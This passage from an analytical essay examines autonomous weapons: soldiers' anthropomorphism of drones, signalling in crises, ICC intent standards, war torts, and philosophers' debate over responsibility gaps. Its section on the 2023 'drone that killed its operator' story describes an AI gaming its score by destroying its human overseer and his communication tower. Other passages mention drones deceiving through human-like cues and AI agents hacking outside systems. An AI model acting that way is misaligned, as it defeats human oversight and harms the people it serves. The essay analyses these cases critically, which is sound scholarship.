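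The time saved is useful only if the sergeant interprets the drone's behavior correctly. Suppose the drone slows down above the bystander because it has lost track of the truck. The sergeant would slow down if she noticed a civilian, so she assumes the drone has noticed the bystander and does not send a warning. Her habit of attributing goals to the drone helped her at the ford, but here it led her to assume that the drone had noticed someone it had not.

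Johnson worries that soldiers may mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence and stop checking its work. They may also feel less responsible for what the team does, or use the machine as a scapegoat when it fails. Calling a machine "ethical" or "responsible" may suggest that it can show mercy. Johnson also fears that soldiers who bond with machine teammates could come to value them above enemy soldiers. He notes, though, that all-human teams also tend to care more about their own members than about the enemy, and that drone pilots often form strong emotional bonds with the people they watch.

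None of this is firmly established. Johnson draws mostly on civilian research, calls much of his discussion speculative, and concedes that the evidence linking anthropomorphism to riskier behaviour and accidents is anecdotal. He does not think this evidence justifies banning human-like designs, and recommends training soldiers about the benefits and risks. The evidence for the benefits is no better, since Cappuccio and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say that experiments on how military personnel experience these machines had only just begun when they wrote.

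The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a designer can make a machine's next move easy to predict without making the machine seem to care. A drone could turn its camera towards wherever it is about to fly, much as a driver signals before turning. A warm voice that says "I'm worried about that woman" would make the drone more likeable, but could also lead the sergeant to stop looking out for her. A trial could compare the two designs by asking soldiers what the drone will do next and what it has detected, then counting their mistakes.

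### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, an AI-controlled drone in a simulation had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it "killed the operator". When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

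Newspapers around the world repeated the story, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is plausible only under certain assumptions, which are easy to miss when it is told in terms of the drone's motives. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids half the strikes. A drone that leaves the operator alone scores 50. If silence counts as permission, a drone that kills the operator scores 100, and enough training could favour that policy. If every strike requires an explicit yes, killing the operator reduces the score to zero. The simulation would also have to include the operator as something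 the drone could hit. The outcome would therefore depend on two or three decisions by the people who built the simulation, although "It killed the operator because he was in its way" makes it sound like a discovery about the drone's character.

The story spread partly because of its mental language and partly because a senior officer had apparently described a real test. But a drone that resents interference is also a familiar character, and listeners found its motive so satisfying that few asked for the scoring rule. The underlying worry isn't foolish, even though the events never happened. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems. Investigators can examine records of those cases, but no such records exist for the 2023 story.

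### When nobody aboard can signal

An enemy also has to judge what a machine is about to do, usually without access to its software or orders. Suppose a small boat approaches a warship and ignores a radio call, a flare and a warning shot. If people are aboard, continuing is strong evidence that they intend to attack, because almost anyone else would turn away in fear. If the boat is uncrewed, its operator may be planning an attack or testing the ship's reaction, but the radio link may also have failed, or the software may be unable to recognise a flare.

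Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 20 approaching boats is an attacker, and that attackers always ignore warnings. If 1 in 50 harmless crewed boats also ignores them, a crewed boat that keeps coming has about a 72 per cent chance of being an attacker. If half of harmless uncrewed boats ignore warnings, the chance for an uncrewed boat is only about 10 per cent, so the warship's crew learns much less from the same behaviour. They may still be more willing to fire on the uncrewed boat, because a mistake would not kill anybody.

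The machine's behaviour may also be deliberately misleading. Cappuccio and colleagues ask how designers can make a machine display, conceal or misrepresent its objectives, depending on who is watching. Johnson suggests that combat drones could learn to suppress human-like cues or use them to deceive. A drone that seems to hesitate might be losing its link, or its designers might have made it hesitate to give the enemy that impression.

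Commanders and governments must also judge an opponent's resolve, meaning how much the opponent will risk to get its way. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go more than how many missiles it had. Sending a crewed aircraft into disputed airspace is evidence that a government cares about the outcome, because it risks the pilot's life, whereas sending a drone risks only money.

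A crisis can be easier to stop when the aircraft shot down had no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died. But the Iranian commanders could not have been sure in advance that he would hold back, and a government that expects its opponent to tolerate the loss of a drone may shoot down more of them.

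Opponents may be less forgiving of a deadly error when a machine makes it. Just Security reports research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate when an AI-directed system makes an error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than when a human makes the same one. They seem to want to punish the rival for handing a lethal decision to a machine, so blaming the software would probably not placate them. Just Security expects states that automate more of their forces to need more diplomacy, including advance agreements on how to interpret each other's machines.

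### RAND's game of thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore how such machines might affect a crisis. The game was set in a future East Asia, where China opposed the United States and Japan, and all sides had many AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Human players chose their side's military and political moves and could change how much autonomy its systems had, from waiting for human approval to acting alone.

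Some of the players raised their systems' autonomy to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. A machine that will respond automatically makes a threat more credible, because its owner cannot back down at the last moment. The signal works only if the other side knows about the setting and believes it, but a drone set to act alone looks the same from outside as one waiting for permission.

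When the autonomous systems acted alone, their speed also led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than humans at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. If an enemy aircraft broke off its approach, a pilot might recognise an offer to stop, while a machine trained to classify threats might register only that the target had become easier to hit.

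They also suggest that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because lives are at stake. But the players did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally.

One game cannot show how often any of this would happen. Its players knew that nobody would die, and people determined the machines' behaviour through rules and judgement, so the game could not show how real software would misread a signal. The finding about the autonomy settings is probably the most useful, because it concerns what the human players chose to do. They used a technical control to send a political message, which the engineers designing that control might not have anticipated.

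## Whose intent does the law of war require?

A commander who sets a weapon to act alone might stand trial if it kills the wrong people, and the judges would ask what she had intended. Most crimes have a physical element, the *actus reus*, and a mental element, the *mens rea*, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that both sides of the debate generally accept that a machine cannot have the mental element. He names Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias as two of the few legal scholars who disagree. If the majority is right, tests of what a drone was pursuing matter in court only as evidence about people, such as what its programmers knew it would do.

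### The crime of attacking civilians

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. A prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, and that the accused intended them to be its object. The attack must also be part of an armed conflict that the accused knew about, but it need not kill anyone. A parallel crime covers attacks on civilian objects, which would include the truck on the road if it was taking water to a village.

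Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for every crime unless another provision sets a different standard. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes the article's definitions. Someone intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The awareness condition covers some side effects, such as the passengers' deaths when a man bombs a plane for the insurance money.

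The crime of attacking civilians seems narrower, because its definition adds the word "intentionally". *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that such crimes require direct intent. On that view, a commander who bombs an ammunition truck, knowing the blast will kill a woman beside it, has not directed an attack against her. Her death falls under a different provision, which covers launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

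A court would therefore assess the two harms on the road separately. It would ask what somebody meant to attack when the truck was hit. It would also ask what somebody knew would happen to the bystander, and whether one death was clearly excessive compared with the military value of destroying a load of ammunition.

### Taking a known risk

People who deploy autonomous weapons will often know that a mistake is possible but not that it will happen. Lawyers call it recklessness to take such a risk without justification. Article 30 appears to exclude recklessness, because "will occur" implies more certainty than "may occur".

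Other courts have been more willing to convict people for taking risks. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held in one case that recklessness was enough for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which Crootof quotes, also counts a person as acting wilfully if they are not certain of a result but accept "the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence, such as failing to think about the consequences.

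Suppose tests showed that the road drone mistakes one water truck in ten for an ammunition truck, and the commander launched it knowing this. A court that accepted recklessness could convict her if it found the risk unjustifiable. The ICC probably could not, because on any one flight the drone would most likely not have attacked a water truck it met. But if her drones met 50 water trucks over a campaign, they would have a more than 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one. She would then know that her orders would destroy a civilian truck, but not which order or which truck. It is doubtful that this knowledge would be enough, because the crime concerns a particular attack.

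### Who could be guilty of what?

It is easy to show that launching the drone caused the harm. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog describes a hypothetical officer who switches on a vehicle's automatic protection system, which then malfunctions and fires into a group of civilians. The post suggests that causation might be easier to prove here than with a human subordinate, because the weapon fired as a result of the officer activating it. But causing an attack does not make someone legally responsible for it without intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains.

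Four parties might have to answer for the road strike at the ICC.

| Party | What could lead to a conviction over the truck | What could lead to a conviction over the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | He launched the drone knowing that it would select a civilian truck | He knew that the strike would cause clearly excessive civilian harm |
| Commander | She ordered attacks on civilian traffic | She knew that her order would cause such harm |
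| Programmer | He built the software to select civilian trucks for somebody's attack | He knew that the attack would cause such harm, and meant to help it happen |
| Manufacturer | Nothing, because the ICC tries only people, though its managers could be guilty | Nothing, with the same exception |

On the facts so far, nobody who sent the drone is guilty over the civilian truck, because they all expected the drone to attack ammunition trucks and none of them meant to attack a civilian one. A human gunner who made the same mistake would also be innocent, but for a slightly different reason. The gunner would have falsely believed that this truck carried ammunition, whereas the people who sent the drone had no belief about this particular truck.

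The bystander's case depends on who knew about her. If the drone predicted her death after the link failed, its log recorded the prediction but no person knew of it, and Article 30 requires a person's knowledge. If the link had held and the operator had seen "one person inside the blast area" on his display, he would have known. Even then, he would be guilty only if her death was clearly excessive compared with the advantage he expected from stopping what he thought was ammunition.

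Programmers are harder to convict than the table might suggest. Heller imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer knew from testing it. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. At the ICC, however, that requires helping "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a programmer who hid the flaw to meet a deadline had no such purpose. It is also unclear whose crime the programmer aided, since the officer is innocent.

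### Why a drone is not a subordinate in law

Commanders can also be liable for failing to act. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable if she has effective control over subordinates, knows or should know about their crimes, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard for military commanders is close to negligence, so it is much easier to meet than Article 30's standard. This makes the doctrine attractive to those who want to hold commanders responsible for what drones do.

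Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. Hepworth and colleagues would have commanders treat machines as subordinates, but a drone that cannot have *mens rea* cannot commit a war crime, so its commander has no crime to prevent or punish. Crootof argues that this limit follows from the doctrine's purpose, which is to address superiors who let crimes happen or encourage more of them by leaving the culprits unpunished.

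Crootof also doubts that a commander has effective control over such a weapon, because nobody can punish it and it may be impossible to stop in time. On the road, the commander could no longer call it off once the link failed. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita without direct evidence linking him to his troops' crimes. Later tribunals rejected strict liability (liability without fault) for commanders.

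The doctrine still covers crimes by the people who program or operate the machine. If the operator sent the drone after traffic he knew was civilian, and his commander found out and did nothing, she could be guilty. The prosecutor might not need to identify the operator. Heller cites an ICTY ruling that it can be enough to prove the culprits belonged to a unit under the superior's control. The same reasoning could apply to a manager if an unidentified programmer on her team committed a crime, although the Rome Statute requires a civilian superior to have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

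### Would soldiers leave a smaller gap?

Heller concedes that some autonomous strikes will kill civilians without anyone being guilty. He doesn't consider this a good reason to prohibit the weapons, because armies of human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody is guilty. In his view, this gap in accountability matters only if machines would widen it. Bo replies that we should not accept the existing gap as the standard. She attributes it partly to laws that focus on intended harm, to a lack of political will, and to the belief that some mistakes in war are inevitable. If governments could narrow the gap, a weapon that kept it the same would not be good enough. Her argument supports reforming the law for both soldiers and machines, but it doesn't show that machines are worse.

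Heller's next premise is that honest mistakes have the same legal effect whoever makes them. A soldier is not guilty of a war crime if he attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he thinks it is a tank, or kills a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. In Heller's view, this is true even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Bo objects that the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout the process of choosing targets, to which AI adds another layer. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of a strike in which the person estimating casualties blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and nobody feels responsible.

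Soldiers and autonomous systems also differ in how they can be held accountable for conduct short of a war crime. The ICRC commentary notes that culpable negligence deserves at least disciplinary sanctions. An army can discipline a gunner who fired without looking properly, but not a drone, and the officer who launched the drone may have followed every procedure.

Critics also worry that the programmers, commanders, manufacturers and officials behind each weapon will blame one another. Heller answers that a prosecutor needs only one guilty person, and that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew about the danger. He also expects orders and programming to leave traces in the machine. Bo thinks the problem goes deeper, because people and software shape each other's decisions. She cites a +972 Magazine report about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people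 as targets. A person approved these strikes, but the software had largely chosen whom to kill, and a source said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was male.

Bo also worries that courts will blame the wrong person. Pilots continued to take the blame for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. Convicting the drone's operator because he was the last person to touch it would fill the accountability gap but would be unfair to him.

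Finally, Heller argues, much as Arkin did, that machines will make fewer mistakes than soldiers, at least in some kinds of combat. Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because militaries keep much of the relevant data secret and there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting. She adds that machines mostly work with people, so it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine caused an error.

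In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that psychologists have studied human decisions under stress and that extensive statistics exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and accepts that machines may never match soldiers in dense cities. The essay does not return to accountability, so it does not answer Bo's objection to the baseline.

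Even with perfect data, the two might disagree about what to count. Suppose soldiers wrongly destroy 10 civilian trucks in every 1,000 strikes, and prosecutors could convict somebody for 4 of them. Drones wrongly destroy 5, but nobody is guilty of any. The number of unpunished errors falls from 6 to 5, while the share that goes unpunished rises from 60 to 100 per cent. Heller would prefer the drones, because he cares about how often such errors happen and treats punishment mainly as a way to prevent future crimes. Someone who thinks each victim's family is owed a culprit might not prefer them.

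Bo notes that nobody had yet faced prosecution for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems. But there are now reports of people dying in attacks that used these systems.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, a report claimed that Ukraine had used ten drones that chose their own targets. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account that the drones had no communications link and relied on onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. The attack happened much earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), published that November, places it near Bakhmut "two years ago" and says at least two combatants were killed. The claim that AI selected the targets rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and as a drone developer he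 has an interest in showing that such drones work.

If the story is true, it probably does not describe a crime. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers, except those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, whether or not anyone chooses each target individually. The legal danger comes from Kokhanovskyy's description of the selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If the people who launched the drones had also known that civilians were there, a statement like this would be strong evidence that they knew the civilians would die.

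### Three civilians in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had selected its own target, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) covered the story the same day. The finding comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up nearby.

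The evidence for autonomy is fairly good but indirect. Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that about five others flying with the one that killed the civilians emitted no radio signals either. Researchers also read unencrypted data from a recovered computer, including images of terrain and code listing the kinds of object it had learned to attack. This somewhat supports Heller's claim that machines leave useful traces.

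Some details are less certain. The Insider says experts found Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while Homeland Security News Wire says the drone that killed the three civilians contained an Nvidia chip. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of recovered hardware showed its Jetson Orin computer, but that doesn't establish what the computer did on 6 July. The overall assessment also comes largely from one side in the war.

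Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". Perhaps nobody did, but that would not necessarily clear the operators. If they knew that the petrol station was a civilian object and sent a drone to blow up its tanks, they intentionally attacked a civilian object, even though the drone missed. Which tank the software selected would make no difference. If the station supplied military vehicles, it might have been a lawful target, and a prosecutor would need to know what civilian harm the operators expected from blowing up propane tanks in a city. In either case, what the operators knew about the station matters more than whether the drone was autonomous.

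### Making somebody pay

The law could hold more people criminally responsible by making recklessness or negligence a crime in more cases. Bo expects the law to shift towards punishing people for failing to supervise machines and for taking foreseeable risks. Crootof resists convicting anyone who acted neither intentionally nor recklessly, because a criminal conviction expresses moral blame. It also seems unfair to convict someone who recklessly took a risk of the same crime as someone who set out to kill civilians. Jens Ohlin, whom Crootof cites, suggests separate grades of offence.

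A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty. Crootof argues that a drone's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether we compare the drone to a rifle or to a soldier. If those actions violate international law, the state must make full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology, even without proof that the drone or anyone else intended the violation.

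Her main example is from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, in a semi-autonomous mode, had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. The crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the aircraft was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

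The families received money, but it took eight years and depended on their government bringing a case. State responsibility also requires a violation. It is debatable whether an army violates the law of war when it hits a water truck that it reasonably mistook for an ammunition truck, and if it doesn't, nobody owes the villagers a new truck.

Crootof proposes a new category, "war torts", to make states more willing to accept responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. A war tort would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a state would be responsible, whether or not it was also a war crime. She thinks states often object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, as the American settlement with Iran suggests. Calling every serious violation a war crime makes states more reluctant, because it implies that someone must be guilty. States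 also have more money than individual officers and can stop buying weapons that prove too expensive to use.

This may not work, because states have shown little interest in international tort law, as Crootof herself notes. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have come into force. A rich state might also treat compensation as a cost of war and keep using the weapons. Crootof accepts some of this because she considers the weapons too useful to prohibit, but her proposal will not satisfy anyone who thinks machines should never select human targets.

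War torts might not help the bystander's family either. If her death was proportionate to the expected advantage, the strike was lawful in that respect and there was no tort. The lawyer Michael Reisman has proposed that states compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone broke the law, which would cover her.

Finding the drone's faults before it killed anyone would be better still. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could have restricted the road drone's use if its software misidentified too many water trucks. The Russian drone's reviewers could have tested whether it flew around buildings. But Bo points out that there is no agreement on how high an error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate. Approval may also lose its value if a weapon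 keeps learning after its review, according to Homeland Security News Wire. And a review doesn't help the people an approved weapon harms.

In 2024 the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a more general approach, which treats AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". They argue that if liability depends on intent, people might escape it by having AI do the harmful act. They think the law should instead hold AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In practice, the people and companies that design and use the programs would have to meet those standards. For the road strike, a court would ask whether a reasonable army would have sent that drone to that road for two hours without a reliable link, and would not need to decide whether the drone intended to hit the truck.

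Ayres and Balkin illustrate their approach with domestic law, including defamation and copyright, where courts have long experience of deciding what is reasonable. There is much less agreement about reasonable care in war. Their approach also suits claims for damages better than criminal trials, because proof that someone acted unreasonably does not show that they meant to do wrong.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued on 13 November 2026, days before a UN conference in Geneva, that existing law assumes a person makes a distinct decision to attack. When a drone loses its link, nobody makes that decision, and there may be no record of what its sensors detected. He called for binding international rules that do not rely on individual intent, with enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

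His case for company liability is stronger than his claim that human decisions have disappeared. The operators at Zaporizhzhia still decided where to send the drone and what it should look for. But a company may know much more than an operator about when its software fails, and the ICC cannot try it. It is hard to decide which companies built the weapon. Nvidia says that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, that the computer is a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, and that it cannot track every unit once resellers have it. Making Nvidia liable might do little to stop the Russian army from buying the computers, and a rule that covered only the Russian developers would be hard to enforce without Russia's help.

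## Is anyone morally responsible if the machine intended nothing?

A court could make a state pay for the water truck without finding that anyone had acted wrongly. It could also acquit everyone of war crimes even if someone had been shamefully careless. Neither verdict would settle who, if anyone, was morally responsible for the bystander's death. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that if a weapon is autonomous enough, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, and that armed forces should therefore not use it.

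### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not made a mistake. It knows that they have surrendered, and perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument goes:

1. A war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
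2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible for it either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he argues, we treat them "like vermin". He thinks their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. As a practical matter, he adds, nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

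He excuses the programmers on two grounds. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He excuses the commander for a similar reason. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, her orders influence its actions but do not determine them.

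The road drone is quite different from Sparrow's aircraft because it attacked the water truck by mistake and people wrote its plans in advance. Sparrow says that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the commander remains responsible, as she would for artillery shells that land off target. By his account, the commander of this drone is therefore responsible. His argument that no one is responsible applies only to a machine that could have chosen otherwise in some stronger sense, and he concedes that this sense has to remain "somewhat mysterious".

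Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that the makers and operators of a learning machine are in principle unable to predict what it will do, and so cannot be morally responsible for it. His argument might apply to a drone that kept learning while it flew. But unpredictability alone is a poor excuse because, as Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, anyone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does.

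Sparrow's stronger claim, that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously, is also doubtful. A man who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder, even though the assassin chose to commit it.

### Child soldiers and collapsing bridges

Sparrow's best evidence for a responsibility gap is the child soldier. A ten-year-old soldier makes decisions that his commander does not control, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks that future weapons will likewise be too autonomous for their commanders to be responsible, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves.

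Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that children can create a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers create such a gap. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. An adult who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit to do it is at least negligent, and so is an officer who gives such a task to a nearly autonomous machine.

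Simpson and Müller do find a different kind of gap. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge to withstand any flood likely to occur within a century, and a worse flood destroys it. If a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. A drug company can likewise be responsible for a rare side effect, and may owe compensation, without being blameworthy for selling a useful drug.

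A weapon's tolerance level would be how reliably it must attack only combatants. Governments would set the level, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions for which the level was set. Each would be to blame for deaths that resulted from their own failure to do their part. If all of them did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame.

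Simpson and Müller answer the objection that it is unfair to make villagers bear this risk so that another country's soldiers can stay safe. They use hypothetical policies, two of them from the philosopher James Lenman. Each policy affects 20 million people who start with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
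| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Minority exposed | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Larger equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Exposing the minority saves more lives than the equal cut but seems wrong, because a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of others. The unequal cut raises nobody's risk. Simpson and Müller think drones could resemble the unequal cut, removing the attacking soldiers from danger and making the villagers somewhat safer. The larger equal cut would be fairer, but no weapon offers it. They therefore permit the weapons provided that civilians face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and that this risk is as low as the technology allows.

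This is a good answer if drones replace soldiers on the same missions. But suppose crewed patrols wrongly kill someone once in 100 missions and drones do so once in 200. If drones are so cheap that the army flies five times as many missions, the villagers' risk rises to two and a half times what it was. Simpson and Müller's condition would then seem to rule the drones out. An army that published only its error rate per strike would not reveal the increased risk.

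If nobody had set a tolerance level before the road drone flew, Simpson and Müller would blame the public authorities for failing to regulate it. If the drone met a proper standard and the strike was a rare failure, they would accept that nobody was to blame, though the bystander's family might still get compensation and an explanation. Sparrow asked for someone who could be held responsible, and it is not obvious that he needs more than their account offers.

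### Agent or tool?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the supposed responsibility gap comes from treating the machine as an agent in one premise and a tool in the next. If the weapon is not a moral agent, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they should have known better and could have acted differently. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for its own decisions, and it may have rights that we violate by reprogramming it or sending it to war.

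Robillard favours treating the weapon as a set of human decisions. He sees no moral difference between a decision procedure that runs as software and one that office workers carry out. In the road case, we would ask who chose the camera, who accepted its error rate, and who approved two hours without a link. He worries that those people will take talk of a responsibility gap as permission not to ask themselves these questions.

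Robillard's choice between agent and tool leaves out dogs and young children, who make decisions of some kind without being morally responsible for them. But this is only weak support for a responsibility gap, because we usually hold someone responsible for a dangerous dog. A commenter on his post raised a more practical difficulty. Even if someone is always responsible, the responsibility may be divided among so many programmers, officers and officials that nobody can work out each person's share.

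### What did the commander control?

Another reply to Sparrow is that a commander can be responsible for a strike without controlling what it hits. The commander controlled whether an armed drone would spend two hours above that road choosing targets, and so whether anything there was at risk from it, even though she did not control which truck it would hit or whether it would hit any. Nobody would excuse a man who fired into a crowd without aiming on the grounds that he did not control whom he hit.

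Unlike the man in the crowd, the commander may have had a good reason to fire, so she can be answerable without being blameworthy. She owes the family an account of why she took the risk, and perhaps an apology, but she may have acted rightly if the risk was small and the ammunition was about to be used against a town. This reply works even for Sparrow's aircraft if the commander could have foreseen that the machine might attack people who had surrendered. It is weaker if nobody could have foreseen that kind of failure. It also makes her responsible for taking a risk, which some people will think is less than being responsible for a death.

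Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how people and machines act together. If a parent tells a child to rake leaves and watches to see that he does it properly, they are doing the job together even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult has a child rob a bank and supervises the robbery, the adult is responsible even though the child holds the gun. Nyholm thinks military robots are in the child's position. Officers set the robots' goals and can stop using them, and engineers change the software when the officers are dissatisfied.

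Nyholm thinks the hard question is which people are most responsible. Companies have given different answers. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. When a man died in a Tesla on autopilot that May, Tesla described the customer as "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who could start or stop the machine, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to watch it, and who broadly understood how it worked.

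During the two hours on the road, nobody could watch or stop the drone. It was following the commander's order, and its developers probably understood it best. Nyholm allows that real gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether, but a lost link is a poor example, since the commander could have anticipated it and set the drone to return. His account does not really depend on the drone being a partner, because the people who used it would still be responsible for what it did if it were only an instrument.

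In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's objection that punishing an officer for something she did not control would be unfair, because she would have agreed to take responsibility. It would also give the bystander's family someone to confront. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, just as a mother who confesses to her son's theft does not become a thief.

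Some philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new cases. We can demand an explanation from one person, criticise another's character and penalise a third. Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. If a weapon caused fewer wrongful deaths and nobody had been careless, he does not see why the lack of a culprit should count heavily against it. Sparrow would answer that the dead were owed respect as well as a lower risk of wrongful death. A government could show some of that respect by investigating each death and telling the family what it found, whether or not anyone was at fault.

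### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser raised a different objection, which would apply even if someone were responsible for every death. According to Robillard's summary in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), they argue that moral reasoning cannot be turned into a set of rules, and that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.

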